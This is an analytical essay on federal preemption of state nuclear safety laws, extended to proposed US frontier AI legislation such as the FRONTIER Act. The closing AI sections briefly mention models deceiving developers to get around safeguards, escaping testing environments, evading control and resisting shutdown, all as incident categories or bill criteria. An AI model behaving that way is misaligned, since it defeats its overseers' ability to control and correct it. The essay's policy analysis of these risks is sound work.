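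Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, agreed that Congress had left private mining to the states and that subsection (k) did not help the company. She did not join Gorsuch's wider warnings about motive, which she thought went beyond the case, and she saw no need to question the rule that a state law may not obstruct Congress's purposes. She also checked her reading of section 274 against the committee reports of 1959. She wrote that subsection (k) "stakes out the boundaries of the preempted field". A state law falls inside that field when it both applies to a federally licensed activity and responds to that activity's radiation hazards. Virginia's law may have responded to the hazards of milling, but it applied only to mining. She pointed out that a mill in Virginia could still lawfully process ore from a mine in North Carolina.

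In a dissent joined by Justices Stephen Breyer and Samuel Alito, Chief Justice John Roberts objected that Gorsuch had refuted an argument nobody had made. Both sides agreed that a state could regulate the safety of uranium mining but not the radiation hazards of mills and tailings. They disagreed about whether it could use its power over mining to control the mills. Roberts thought the 1983 decision had answered this. California's law did not claim to regulate the construction or operation of reactors either, yet the Court had examined its purpose and upheld it only because it found an economic one. Virginia had not yet offered a comparable reason, though Roberts accepted that it might if the case continued. He warned that without some inquiry into purpose, a state could block a nuclear facility by denying it police and fire services, and he cited a case in which something like this had happened.

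Roberts had the better reading of the 1983 decision, and Gorsuch nearly conceded this when he wrote that the case might be close if that decision and its successors were the only guide. But the six justices in the majority had the stronger argument on the statute itself. It would be odd to treat an activity as part of an occupied field when Congress had twice declined, in 1946 and 1954, to put it under the licensing system. SCOTUSblog reported at the time that the ruling gave no clear answer on what role a state's purpose should play. The ruling left the core of the field alone, and none of the nine justices suggested that a state could set radiation rules for reactors or, without an agreement, for uranium mills.

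### Four explanations of the result

The dates are strong evidence against federal ownership as an explanation. Congress repealed section 52 in August 1964, five years before Northern States Power sued Minnesota. If states had lost authority because the United States owned the fuel, they should have begun to regain that authority then, but no judge in these cases suggested that they had. The Eighth Circuit mentioned private ownership of special nuclear material in a footnote and drew no conclusion from it. Its 1971 ruling is an imperfect test, because power reactors could still run on leased government fuel until June 1973. That was no longer allowed by 1983, when the Supreme Court described the field more broadly than before.

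Federal title also never covered much of what Minnesota wanted to limit. The radioactive gases and liquids that a reactor releases consist largely of byproduct material, which private parties had been able to own since 1954. Ownership did matter in the Virginia case, but there it helped the state. Gorsuch inferred from the federal government's power to buy or condemn uranium land that it had no control over private mining until it did so.

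Comprehensive licensing is a better explanation, because the federal field ends where the licensing system ends. Reactors, mills and fuel need federal permission on safety grounds, and states may not regulate their radiation hazards without authority from Congress. States may ban uranium mining on private land, which needs no such permission, and may decide whether a region needs more electricity, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not decide. The U.S. Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in 1983, when it contrasted nuclear regulation with an older case about a hydroelectric dam. States could not veto the dam because Congress had made the federal power agency responsible for comprehensive planning, including whether the project was the right size. Congress had given the NRC no such responsibility. The scope of the federal field therefore depends less on how detailed a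 licensing scheme is than on which question the federal agency answers when it grants a licence.

However, licensing explains what the field covers better than it explains why states are excluded from it. Judge Van Oosterhout accepted the whole licensing system and still would have let Minnesota add stricter limits. The system was largely complete in 1954, yet in 1957 the Commission proposed letting states adopt radiation standards alongside its own. Even Judge Devitt, who ruled for the company, found no clear answer in the 1954 Act. A reader with only that Act could reasonably have concluded that Congress had set a federal minimum, which states could exceed.

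Section 274 supplied the missing step, but the judges in the three cases disagreed about what Congress had done by adding it. Devitt thought that Congress had preempted state law in 1959. The Eighth Circuit thought that the 1959 amendment recognised an exclusive authority that already existed, and White likewise dated the division of powers to 1954. On White's account, the exclusive power predated section 274, so a court could have found the field occupied without it. None of the three decisions tested this. Neither did the California trial court ruling that Devitt cited, which held federal authority over radioactive waste to be exclusive, because it came in 1960, the year after Congress passed the amendment.

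Nuclear energy began as a federal monopoly, which also explains why judges read the Act's silence against the states. The presumption in favour of state law covers subjects that states have long governed, and states had no history of governing reactors. The Eighth Circuit asked what authority Congress had given the states in 1954, rather than what it had taken from them, and found that Congress had given them none over radiation. But the federal government had never monopolised private uranium mining, and Gorsuch began from the states' "historic authority" over it, so the Act's silence favoured Virginia.

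However, the earlier federal monopoly does not by itself show that Congress kept safety exclusively federal. Until 1954 the monopoly covered every aspect of nuclear power plants, including whether to build them, yet states gained authority over the economics of private plants as soon as there were any. Congress could have given states authority over safety too. To explain why it did not, a court has to return to the licensing provisions and section 274. The historical argument may also persuade fewer judges now. Gorsuch and the two justices who joined him would rely only on the statute's text and structure, and a monopoly that Congress abolished decades ago is at most context for reading the statute.

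The best explanation seems to combine the other three. The monopoly removed the usual presumption in favour of state law, the licensing provisions identified the questions that federal officials were to decide, and section 274 made it hard to believe that states could decide them too. Section 274 probably mattered most, because without it the Eighth Circuit would have had neither its main textual argument nor the committee report it used to confirm that argument.

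### Which provisions carried weight

The table sets the main provisions against the three decisions. "Lead" means Gorsuch's opinion in *Virginia Uranium*, "concurrence" means Ginsburg's and "dissent" means Roberts's.

| Provision | *Northern States* (1971) | *Pacific Gas* (1983) | *Virginia Uranium* (2019) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 274(b): agreements with states | States have no authority over radiation hazards without one | One of the limited ways in which states gain safety powers | Lead: lets the NRC share its powers but gives it no new ones | Heavy |
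| Section 274(c): authority the Commission must keep | Covers reactors and therefore their discharges | Reserves reactors to the Commission alone | Lead: marks reactors as a core federal concern | Heavy |
| Section 274(k): other purposes | Implies that states had no power over radiation hazards | Underscores the line between safety and other purposes | Lead: protects state law. Concurrence: marks the field's boundary. Dissent: supports a test of purpose | Heavy, mainly on where the field ends |
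| Licensing of materials (sections 53, 57, 62 and 81) | Part of a pervasive scheme | Leaves the states no role | Section 62 starts after mining, so the ban stands | Heavy |
| Licensing of reactors (sections 101 to 104 and 182 to 189) | Further evidence of intent | The Commission alone judges the safety of construction and operation | A contrast with mining | Substantial |
| Section 271: electricity | No role | Confirms that need and cost belong to the states | Concurrence: an example of state power | Heavy, but only as a limit on the field |
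| Sections 65 to 67: uranium deposits and land | No role | No role | Lead and concurrence: show that private mining stayed with the states | Heavy, for mining only |
| Findings and purposes (sections 1 to 3) | Support uniform rules and a federal balance between safety and progress | Promote nuclear power, but not at any cost | Lead: refuses to enforce aims that Congress did not enact | Supporting |
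| The monopoly of 1946 | Starting point for reading the later Acts | Background to the 1954 Act | No role | Background, though it shaped the default |
| Section 52: federal title | History only | No role | No role | Background |
| Inspection and penalties (sections 161 and 221 to 234) | A general reference to enforcement | No role | No role | Background |

No judge in these cases rested the result on the Commission's inspectors and fines (the bottom row), although these are what a plant's staff encounter most often. They mattered only as part of the "pervasive" scheme that the Eighth Circuit described, which included both the Commission's rules and how it enforced them.

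Enforcement still matters to whether Congress has occupied a field. Federal officials did all the enforcing at Monticello, so Minnesota could not point to any role Congress had given it there. If Congress had asked state inspectors to enforce federal radiation limits at reactors, or had let state attorneys general sue over violations, the company would have found it much harder to argue that states had no place in reactor safety.

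## Which state laws fall inside the nuclear safety field

A state may not limit the radiation that a reactor gives off, but it may require the reactor's owner to pay the minimum wage. Many state laws are harder to place, because they restrict what happens at a nuclear site, or cost its owner money, without setting a radiation standard. Courts can sort them by taking four steps:

1. Ask whether the Commission regulates the activity at all. If it does not, the state's reasons for acting hardly matter, which is why Virginia could ban uranium mining on private land.
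2. Ask whether the state acted to guard against radiation. If it did, and the activity is one that section 274(c) reserves to the Commission, federal law preempts the state law.
3. Ask whether the law has a direct and substantial effect on operators' decisions about radiological safety. If it does, it can fall even if the state had some other purpose.
4. Ask whether Congress preserved the state remedy. If so, the remedy survives even though it puts pressure on operators to change their safety practices.

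No Supreme Court opinion sets out all four steps together. In *Holtec International v. The State of New York* (2025), U.S. District Judge Kenneth Karas combined activity, purpose and effect in a test he adopted from a 2023 decision in Minnesota. The step about remedies comes from *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984). A state law that passes the first step may still not survive, because under Karas's test a law can be preempted for its effect whether or not it regulates an activity listed in section 274(c).

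### When the state's purpose is radiation safety

Vermont tried to close its only nuclear plant, Vermont Yankee, and failed largely because of what its legislators had said. A 2006 statute barred the plant from running after March 2012 without the legislature's approval. The NRC renewed the plant's licence for another twenty years in 2011, the legislature withheld its approval, and the owner, Entergy, sued. Vermont offered reasons that had worked for California in 1983, such as the state's need for power and the economic impact of long-term waste storage.

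In *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin* (2013), the Second Circuit compared those reasons with the legislative record. One speaker had said, as Karas recounts, "Okay, let's find another word for safety", and another had said that "only the feds are allowed to think of safety issues". The court found that these were more than stray remarks by a few members. It concluded that the people who drafted and passed the law had consistently tried to hide their concern about radiation behind wording they thought a court would accept, and it held the law preempted.

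Karas saw some tension between that inquiry and *Virginia Uranium*, in which Justice Gorsuch warned judges against searching for hidden motives. He resolved it by adopting the narrowest ground shared by the six justices in the majority, which allows a court to examine a state law's purpose when the law encroaches on an activity that section 274(c) reserves for federal regulation. Running a reactor is such an activity, so Vermont's purpose would probably still count against the state today.

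In the late 1990s a group of utilities leased land from the Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians, southwest of Salt Lake City, to store up to 40,000 metric tons of spent nuclear fuel. Utah tried to keep the fuel out with laws that required a state licence for such a site, stopped counties from providing it with police, fire protection and other services, and made the operator pay in advance towards the cost of possible accidents. The Tenth Circuit held these laws preempted in *Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians v. Nielson* (2004). It also rejected state officials' argument that preemption depended on a precise calculation of what the laws would cost the operator.

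The ban on services is the most instructive of Utah's laws. States ordinarily oversee policing and firefighting, and the NRC licenses neither. But a state that withdraws these services only from a spent fuel store is using them to decide whether the store can operate. Chief Justice Roberts described this danger in his *Virginia Uranium* dissent.

### When a law changes operators' safety decisions

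In *English v. General Electric Co.* (1990), a unanimous decision about a whistleblower, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a safety purpose can bring a state law into the nuclear safety field, but that a law without one can also fall inside it.

Vera English was a laboratory technician at General Electric's nuclear fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina. In February 1984 she complained to her managers and the NRC that colleagues were leaving radioactive spills uncleaned. When the company did nothing, she deliberately left uranium on a work table, outlined the spots in red tape, and a few days later showed her supervisor that they were still there. General Electric accused her of knowingly failing to clean up contamination, moved her to other work and ended her employment that July.

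A 1978 federal law forbids nuclear employers to retaliate against employees who report safety violations. An administrative judge found that General Electric had broken this law, but the Secretary of Labor dismissed English's complaint because she had missed a thirty-day deadline. She then sued under North Carolina law for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She alleged the company had marched her out of the laboratory under guard, kept her under constant surveillance and isolated her from coworkers, even at lunch.

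General Electric argued that everything the federal whistleblower law covered was part of nuclear safety and therefore closed to the states. The Court rejected this argument because it would also stop a state from prosecuting an employer who hired thugs to assault a whistleblower. English, supported by the federal government, argued that a state law with a non-safety rationale could never fall inside the field. The Court rejected this too. It had said in 1983 that state rules directly affecting the radiological safety of a plant's construction or operation would intrude on the NRC's authority even if the state had other reasons for them.

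The Court therefore treated the state law as preempted only if it had a "direct and substantial effect" on operators' decisions about radiological safety levels. English's claim might have some effect, because an employer that finds retaliation expensive may respond to complaints by changing its safety practices instead. The Court considered that effect too indirect and too small. It also found it speculative that the option of suing later under state law would lead employees to ignore the federal procedure and leave the government uninformed.

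Lower courts have applied the same test to many kinds of state law, several of which Karas reviews:

| State law | Effect on safety decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage and child labour laws (an example in *English*) | They may alter how an operator divides its budget | Not preempted |
| A glider pilot's claim that a plant negligently reported him to the police (*Cox*, 2017) | Liability would bear on how the plant responds to a possible threat | Preempted |
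| A disability claim by a worker whose employer regarded him as an alcoholic (*Boldt*, 2016) | The operator must risk liability or give him unrestricted access to protected areas | Preempted |
| Washington's limits on radioactive and hazardous waste at a federal site (*Manning*, 2008) | They change federal decisions about whether and when to ship waste there | Preempted |
| A payment to Vermont's clean energy fund as a condition of building dry fuel storage (*Vermont Yankee*, 2012) | It could deter a utility from building the storage | The court thought it could have the required effect |

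The disability claim shows that a state law can be preempted even if it was not written to address radiation. Minnesota's ban on discrimination still applies to most of what a nuclear employer does. It was preempted only where it would have determined who could walk unescorted through a protected area, because federal rules require the operator to judge whether those people are trustworthy.

### Why the damages in *Silkwood* survived

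In *Silkwood*, the Court upheld a state's power to allow large awards of damages for radiation injuries, even though such awards would seem to fail this test. The Court later accepted in *English* that these awards affect operators' main safety decisions far more than a whistleblower's claim does.

Karen Silkwood was a laboratory analyst at Kerr-McGee's plant near Crescent, Oklahoma, which made plutonium fuel pins for reactors. On November 5, 1974, monitors detected plutonium on her hands, arm, neck and hair after she had been grinding samples. The company decontaminated her, but monitors found more plutonium on her the next day, although she had done only paperwork in the laboratory. They found more again on November 7, as she arrived for work. A team sent to her apartment found plutonium in the kitchen, bathroom and bedroom, and many of her belongings had to be destroyed. She died in an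 unrelated car accident on November 13.

Her father sued under Oklahoma law. Kerr-McGee agreed that the plutonium had come from its plant but claimed that she had taken it to embarrass the company. The jury expressly rejected that claim and awarded $500,000 for her injuries, $5,000 for her property and $10 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others. An appeals court struck out the injury award because it thought Oklahoma's workers' compensation law provided the only remedy for her injuries, and it struck out the punitive award as preempted.

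The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the ruling on punitive damages by five votes to four. Justice White wrote the opinion, as he had in the 1983 case on California's moratorium. He accepted that Congress had kept states out of safety regulation because it thought the Commission was better qualified to set technical standards. He wrote that this might have ruled out damages under state law as well if there were nothing else to consider.

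But Congress had provided no federal remedy for people injured by radiation, and White found it hard to believe that Congress had taken away their state remedy without saying so. Later federal legislation on nuclear accidents assumed that victims could sue under state law. Punitive damages had long been part of state law, so Kerr-McGee had to show that Congress meant to exclude them, which it failed to do. The damages also did not conflict with the NRC's penalties, since a company could pay both.

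If Oklahoma had passed a statute fining plutonium plants $10 million for a serious escape, federal law would have preempted it, but an Oklahoma jury could make a company pay that amount in damages for the same escape. According to evidence at trial, one federal official doubted that Kerr-McGee had kept exposure as low as reasonably achievable, but the Commission's investigation of the incident found only one violation, a failure to record the dates of two urine samples. White acknowledged the "tension" between barring state safety regulation and allowing state damages, and concluded that Congress had chosen to tolerate it.

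The appeals court had reasoned that a punitive award meant to deter future practices intrudes on federal regulation as much as a statute does. Deterrence is a fair account of the purpose of such awards, and the four dissenters would have barred this one. Congress plainly expected victims to recover their losses, but the majority had weaker evidence that Congress also meant to allow punitive damages. The majority's ruling on those damages depended heavily on requiring Kerr-McGee to prove that Congress had excluded them.

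### The Price-Anderson Act

The legislation that White relied on began as protection for the industry. After 1954, companies considering nuclear power feared that lawsuits over a single accident could bankrupt them. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a licensed facility could be required to carry up to $60 million of private insurance. The government would pay the next $500 million, and total liability for one incident was capped at $560 million. An accident that caused $800 million of harm would have left victims $240 million short unless Congress voted more money.

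Congress left the question of who deserved compensation to state tort law instead of writing federal rules, then adjusted the results. From 1966, the Commission could require licensees to give up certain defences after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". These included arguing that they were not at fault and relying on a state deadline for suing that was shorter than ten years.

In the Price-Anderson Amendments Act of 1988, Congress turned these state claims into federal ones, called "public liability actions". A federal court can hear a suit over a nuclear incident even if the victim filed it in a state court. Under section 11(hh) (42 U.S.C. § 2014(hh)), the court applies the substantive rules of the state where the incident happened, unless they are inconsistent with the liability scheme in section 170 (42 U.S.C. § 2210). Congress also barred punitive damages against anyone whom the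 United States must indemnify for the incident. Silkwood's father had won such damages, but the scheme did not cover her contamination.

Federal law can also displace part of the state rules that remain. In litigation over the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the Third Circuit held in 1995 that federal radiation limits determined how careful the operator had to be. Plaintiffs could seek compensation under state law but could not ask a jury to apply a stricter limit.

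This history also explains why *Silkwood* would not have saved Utah's demand for advance payment from preemption. Congress expected state courts to award damages to people after they were hurt, but Utah wanted money before any injury, as a condition of fuel storage that the NRC might license.

### New York's ban on discharges into the Hudson

New York's attempt to keep radioactive water out of the Hudson involves all four steps. The last reactor at the Indian Point plant in Buchanan, New York, shut down in 2021. Holtec International, which is dismantling the plant, planned to release more than a million gallons of water into the river in batches of 20,000 to 30,000 gallons, according to WAMC's *New York challenges federal ruling allowing wastewater dumping at Indian Point* (2025). The water contains tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that treatment cannot practically remove. The plant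 had released millions of gallons of such water while it was running. New York itself estimated the exposure from the plant's liquid discharges at about a thousandth of the 25-millirem safety limit, roughly the radiation an average American receives from all sources in twenty minutes.

In February 2023, State Senator Peter Harckham introduced a bill titled "Prohibition against radiological pollution". In his supporting memorandum, he mentioned property values but began with drinking water and warned of a "possible health risk". In May, he and Assembly Member Dana Levenberg introduced a narrower bill, which they justified only by harm to the local economy. That bill became law in August and prohibits anyone from discharging "any radiological substance" into the Hudson while decommissioning a nuclear plant, but only "to the extent not subject to preemption by federal law". Holtec sued in April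 2024, and Judge Karas ruled for the company on September 24, 2025.

Karas first considered whether section 274(c) reserved the activity to the Commission. The section reserves the "construction and operation" of reactors, but Holtec did not answer New York's argument that dismantling a plant is not operating it, so Karas treated the point as abandoned. The section also reserves disposal in the "ocean or sea", which does not include the Hudson. He relied instead on the clause about waste that the Commission considers too hazardous to be disposed of without its licence. New York argued that the water was too weakly radioactive to be a hazard. Karas read the clause as covering any material whose disposal requires a licence, however low the dose, and Indian Point's licences required it to follow the NRC's disposal rules.

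Because the law regulated an activity reserved to the federal government, Karas went on to consider its purpose, a question he described as "a close call". Holtec pointed to the February bill, but Karas gave it little weight because it had not passed. Holtec also argued that the economic harm came entirely from fear of radiation, and the sponsors had more or less agreed. Levenberg said that news of a discharge would dampen tourism and property values, and Harckham said that it caused panic. But both insisted that the bill was about the economy. Karas thought they had openly tried to use the opening that the Supreme Court left in 1983, unlike Vermont's legislators, who had disguised their reasons. He could not find that the legislature's primary purpose was radiation safety.

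New York also lost its argument about the ban's effect. Its lawyers said that Holtec had other safe ways to dispose of the water and had not shown that the ban would make anyone less safe. Karas answered that the test in *English* concerns operators' decisions about safety levels, so Holtec did not have to prove a change in safety. Because the ban ruled out a method that federal regulators accept, Holtec would have to investigate alternatives, such as mixing the water with clay and shipping it away by truck or train, storing it in vented tanks or letting it evaporate. It would then have to choose one and make sure that it met the NRC's rules.

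This is persuasive on directness, since the law restricted where the operator could put radioactive waste. Karas said less about what makes an effect substantial. On his reasoning, almost any state rule that prohibits a federally accepted disposal method would be preempted, even if the operator could switch methods cheaply and nobody's exposure changed much. A state's economic purpose would then rarely protect a law about how a licensee handles radioactive material from preemption. That fits the Court's 1983 remark about non-safety rules for building and running a plant, but it means an economic purpose would mainly protect laws about whether to have a plant at all.

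Karas did not discuss the last step, but it would not have helped New York. The ban is not a remedy for people injured by radiation, and the states' Clean Air Act authority does not cover liquids. Oddly, New York could set its own limit on the tritium if Holtec let the water at Indian Point evaporate.

New York appealed in October 2025. The Second Circuit heard the case on October 15, 2026, according to National Law Review's *What We Are Reading* (2026), and does not appear to have ruled by early December. Mehta (2026) reported in *2nd Circ. Doubts NY's Power To Regulate Nuclear Discharge* that the judges seemed sceptical of the state's position and asked why the discharges were not part of the plant's operations. If the court decides that the discharges are part of operations, it could place the ban within the clause on reactor operation, which Holtec neglected to defend.

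### Does careful drafting pay?

Critics of purpose tests object that they reward legislators for choosing the right words. The Second Circuit acknowledged this danger in *Shumlin*, observing that if judges had to believe whatever purpose a legislature announced, states could defeat nearly any federal law they disliked by publishing a committee report that named some other interest. New York's experience gives the objection some support. The sponsors of its law changed their rationale from health to property values in about three months and kept to it in debate. The law passed the purpose test, while Vermont's, whose legislators had been franker, failed. The two states may have differed less in people's worries than in how well their legislators understood the case law.

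The best answer to this objection is that the effect test does not depend on a law's wording. New York's ban passed the inquiry into purpose because of how it was drafted, but it was still preempted because it dictated how Holtec could dispose of its water. Courts also look past a law's stated purpose, as they did with Vermont's, but that only partly answers the objection, because it gives the next legislature a reason to say less. The objection still mostly holds for laws about whether a state wants a plant, such as California's moratorium.

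Massachusetts may test that reply with a law that shows no sign of clever drafting. The state's Ocean Sanctuaries Act bars new discharges of industrial waste into Cape Cod Bay, whether or not the waste is radioactive. Holtec also owns the closed Pilgrim plant on the bay, and in July 2024 the state's environment department refused to let it release up to 1.1 million gallons of wastewater there. The department's commissioner upheld the refusal in September 2026 and relied on *Virginia Uranium*, according to Connecticut Public's *Pilgrim nuclear plant loses appeal on releasing radioactive water* (2026). Her decision is an agency's view of its own powers, and Holtec can challenge it in court.

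Massachusetts has a much stronger case than New York on the purpose of its law. Its case may be weaker on the activity being regulated, because section 274(c) expressly reserves the disposal of nuclear waste at sea for the NRC. The two states are in nearly the same position on effect, since each has blocked the operator's preferred way of disposing of radioactive water. Some of Pilgrim's water has been evaporating, and people on both sides of the dispute have suggested that this could be more hazardous than releasing it into the bay. If they are right, the choice between air and water is a decision about radiological safety, and a court that followed Karas would probably leave it to Holtec and the NRC.

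## What frontier AI bills would let the federal government do

As of December 2026, nobody in the United States needs a federal licence to train or release an AI model. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan House bill, would require federal licences only for the private auditors who assess the largest developers. The Secretary of Commerce could halt a dangerous model in an emergency, but no official would approve models beforehand.

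Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with two more members from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). They had spent seven weeks revising part of an earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in response to comments, according to a Trahan press release on Capitol Releases. The bill would give most day-to-day powers to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary would appoint.

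### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, counting later fine-tuning. A data centre sustaining 100 billion billion operations a second would pass that mark in under twelve days. Any company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. Its duties then depend on what it and its affiliates have earned and spent over the previous three years:

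| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Also register, publish a safety framework and hire a yearly auditor |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Also hire a federally licensed organization for continuing assessment |

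Under the revenue test, a company that had spent $8 billion on AI but had not yet sold anything would stay in the lowest tier and would not have to register or publish a safety framework, however capable its models were.

The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to consider advances in hardware and algorithms when reviewing them, but those advances are mostly reasons to lower the computing threshold, because they let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission more freedom to extend its authority to new materials and equipment.

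Most of the bill's safety duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways. It could give someone help that is not publicly available in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. It could carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice to thousands of patients, one at a time, would fall outside the definition.

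### Registration and disclosure

Under section 4(k) of the bill, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. Section 101 of the Atomic Energy Act also starts from a prohibition. But the AI bill contains no approval step, so the Under Secretary could not turn a company away because its model looked dangerous.

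The statement would cover the company's names, offices, contact people and owners, but not its models. A privately held developer would have to list everyone with a stake of at least 5 percent, including people who had given up such a stake in the past five years. A publicly traded developer would list only owners of 50 percent or more. Developers would renew the statement every year, or sooner if the information changed or they transferred ownership of a model. The Under Secretary would publish a list of the companies that had filed.

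The safety framework that large developers publish would contain much more. It would describe the thresholds, chosen by the company, for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how the company tests models against them, how it protects model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write minimum requirements for these frameworks, but it is unclear how extensive those could be. The regulations must "at a minimum" cover every item the bill lists, which leaves room for more, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the rulemaking power as "narrow".

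The bill would require large developers to comply with their own published frameworks, so a company that broke its own rules would also break federal law. The technical specifications in a reactor's licence bind its operator in a similar way, but the Commission approves them first and has to agree to most changes. An AI developer could rewrite its framework without permission and publish its reasons up to thirty days later, as long as the new version met the federal minimum.

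Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on a new or substantially changed model by the day it released the model. The report would cover the model's intended uses, restrictions on it and the results of any catastrophic risk assessment under the developer's framework. Developers could redact trade secrets and security details but would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Large developers would also report confidentially, normally every three months, on the risks of models they use only internally.

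Developers would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" after learning enough to reasonably believe one had happened. Such incidents include the theft of model weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards in a way that markedly increases catastrophic risk. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

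Representative Erin Houchin, one of the original sponsors, pointed to a model that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. She called it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But the bill would keep incident reports confidential. The Under Secretary would share them with state attorneys general who asked, and would give Congress and the President only anonymous, combined information once a year. The public would probably still depend on the company or the victims to disclose such an incident.

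Other proposals would also give the government more information. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Senator Maria Cantwell's policy framework would require prompt reports of dangerous cyber capabilities, failed safeguards and unsafe "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design more capable ones. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further by letting the Energy Department demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. Under the FRONTIER Act, such material would go mainly to private auditors.

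### Licensed auditors

The FRONTIER Act provides for two kinds of outside review. A large developer would have to hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own framework. The auditor would not need a licence, but neither party could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. A very large developer would also have to hire an independent verification organization, or verifier, to judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions were good enough.

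A model passes the bill's test if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass despite a risk that would disqualify a less useful one. Nuclear law is stricter on this point, because a reactor has to provide adequate protection however useful its electricity would be.

To get a licence, a verifier would submit a plan describing its tests, methods and staff qualifications. The Under Secretary would have to find that the verifier was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate to ensure that the models it assessed met the benefit test. Verifiers would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. If new information undermined an earlier finding, they would have seven days to say so. The Under Secretary could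 order an extra assessment at any time to check a verifier's findings or follow up on an incident.

Suppose a verifier reports on June 1 that a company's safeguards against bioweapons are too weak and recommends a fix. By June 15, the company must describe what it has done or plans to do. The verifier has another seven days to say whether that response is adequate. By July 1, the company must send the key findings, including the verifier's opinion, to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

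Section 5 requires the company to respond to the recommendation, but the bill does not require it to make the fix. The company could be fined for failing to respond or for lying, but not simply for declining. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but that phrase appears in a list of rules for verifiers and is probably about them. The government might be able to act if the company had also broken its own framework or the federal minimum for frameworks. Otherwise, it could do little beyond ordering another assessment until the danger justified an emergency order.

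Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but asked for more tools to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". If an NRC inspector found an equivalent gap at a reactor, the NRC could change the licence, fine the operator or shut the plant down.

Verifiers would face little direct punishment for poor work. Developers would choose their own verifier, so lenient verifiers might attract more clients. The bill sets no fine for a verifier that misleads the government. People could sue one only for death or serious physical injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The main sanction is loss of the licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if models the verifier had approved turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless the verifier had reported the problem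 and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. That exception gives verifiers a good reason to report problems, but a verifier could still profit from leniency for years before anyone noticed.

The assessments could also be slow to start. Very large developers would have a year to hire a verifier, starting when the Under Secretary first licensed one with capacity to take on clients. If nobody qualified, the duty would never begin. If the President signed the bill on July 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due by December 28. If the first suitable verifier then got its licence in mid-2028, developers could wait until mid-2029 to hire one.

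Other proposals would have the government test models itself. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department would run the evaluations, including classified tests. Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act would create a process for testing and verifying models led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, and would prohibit software meant to bypass safety controls. (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have an unrelated outline with the same name.)

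### Permission before training or release

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer decides whether to train a model and when to release it. It has to explain in its framework how it decides, but no verifier or official has to agree. TerraPower, by contrast, needed the NRC's permission to start building its reactor and will need it again to operate the plant.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes closer to requiring a licence. It would ban developers from releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless they took part in the Energy Department's evaluation programme. But a developer that cooperated fully could still release a model that got terrible results, unless Congress passed another law to stop it. The department would have to recommend options for permanent federal oversight, so the senators may have seen the programme as a first step towards a licence.

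The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in both houses in September 2026, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorization, and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. The scope of the ban depends heavily on whether a system would have to meet all of these criteria or only some, since many ordinary software tools speed up AI research, which is far less alarming than resisting shutdown.

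Of the current bills, this one is the closest to nuclear law in what it forbids. But the Atomic Energy Act banned unlicensed reactors and provided a way to get a licence at the same time, while Sanders and Casar would stop the activity first and set up the agency later. Representative Ro Khanna, who cosponsored their bill, reportedly plans his own bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place.

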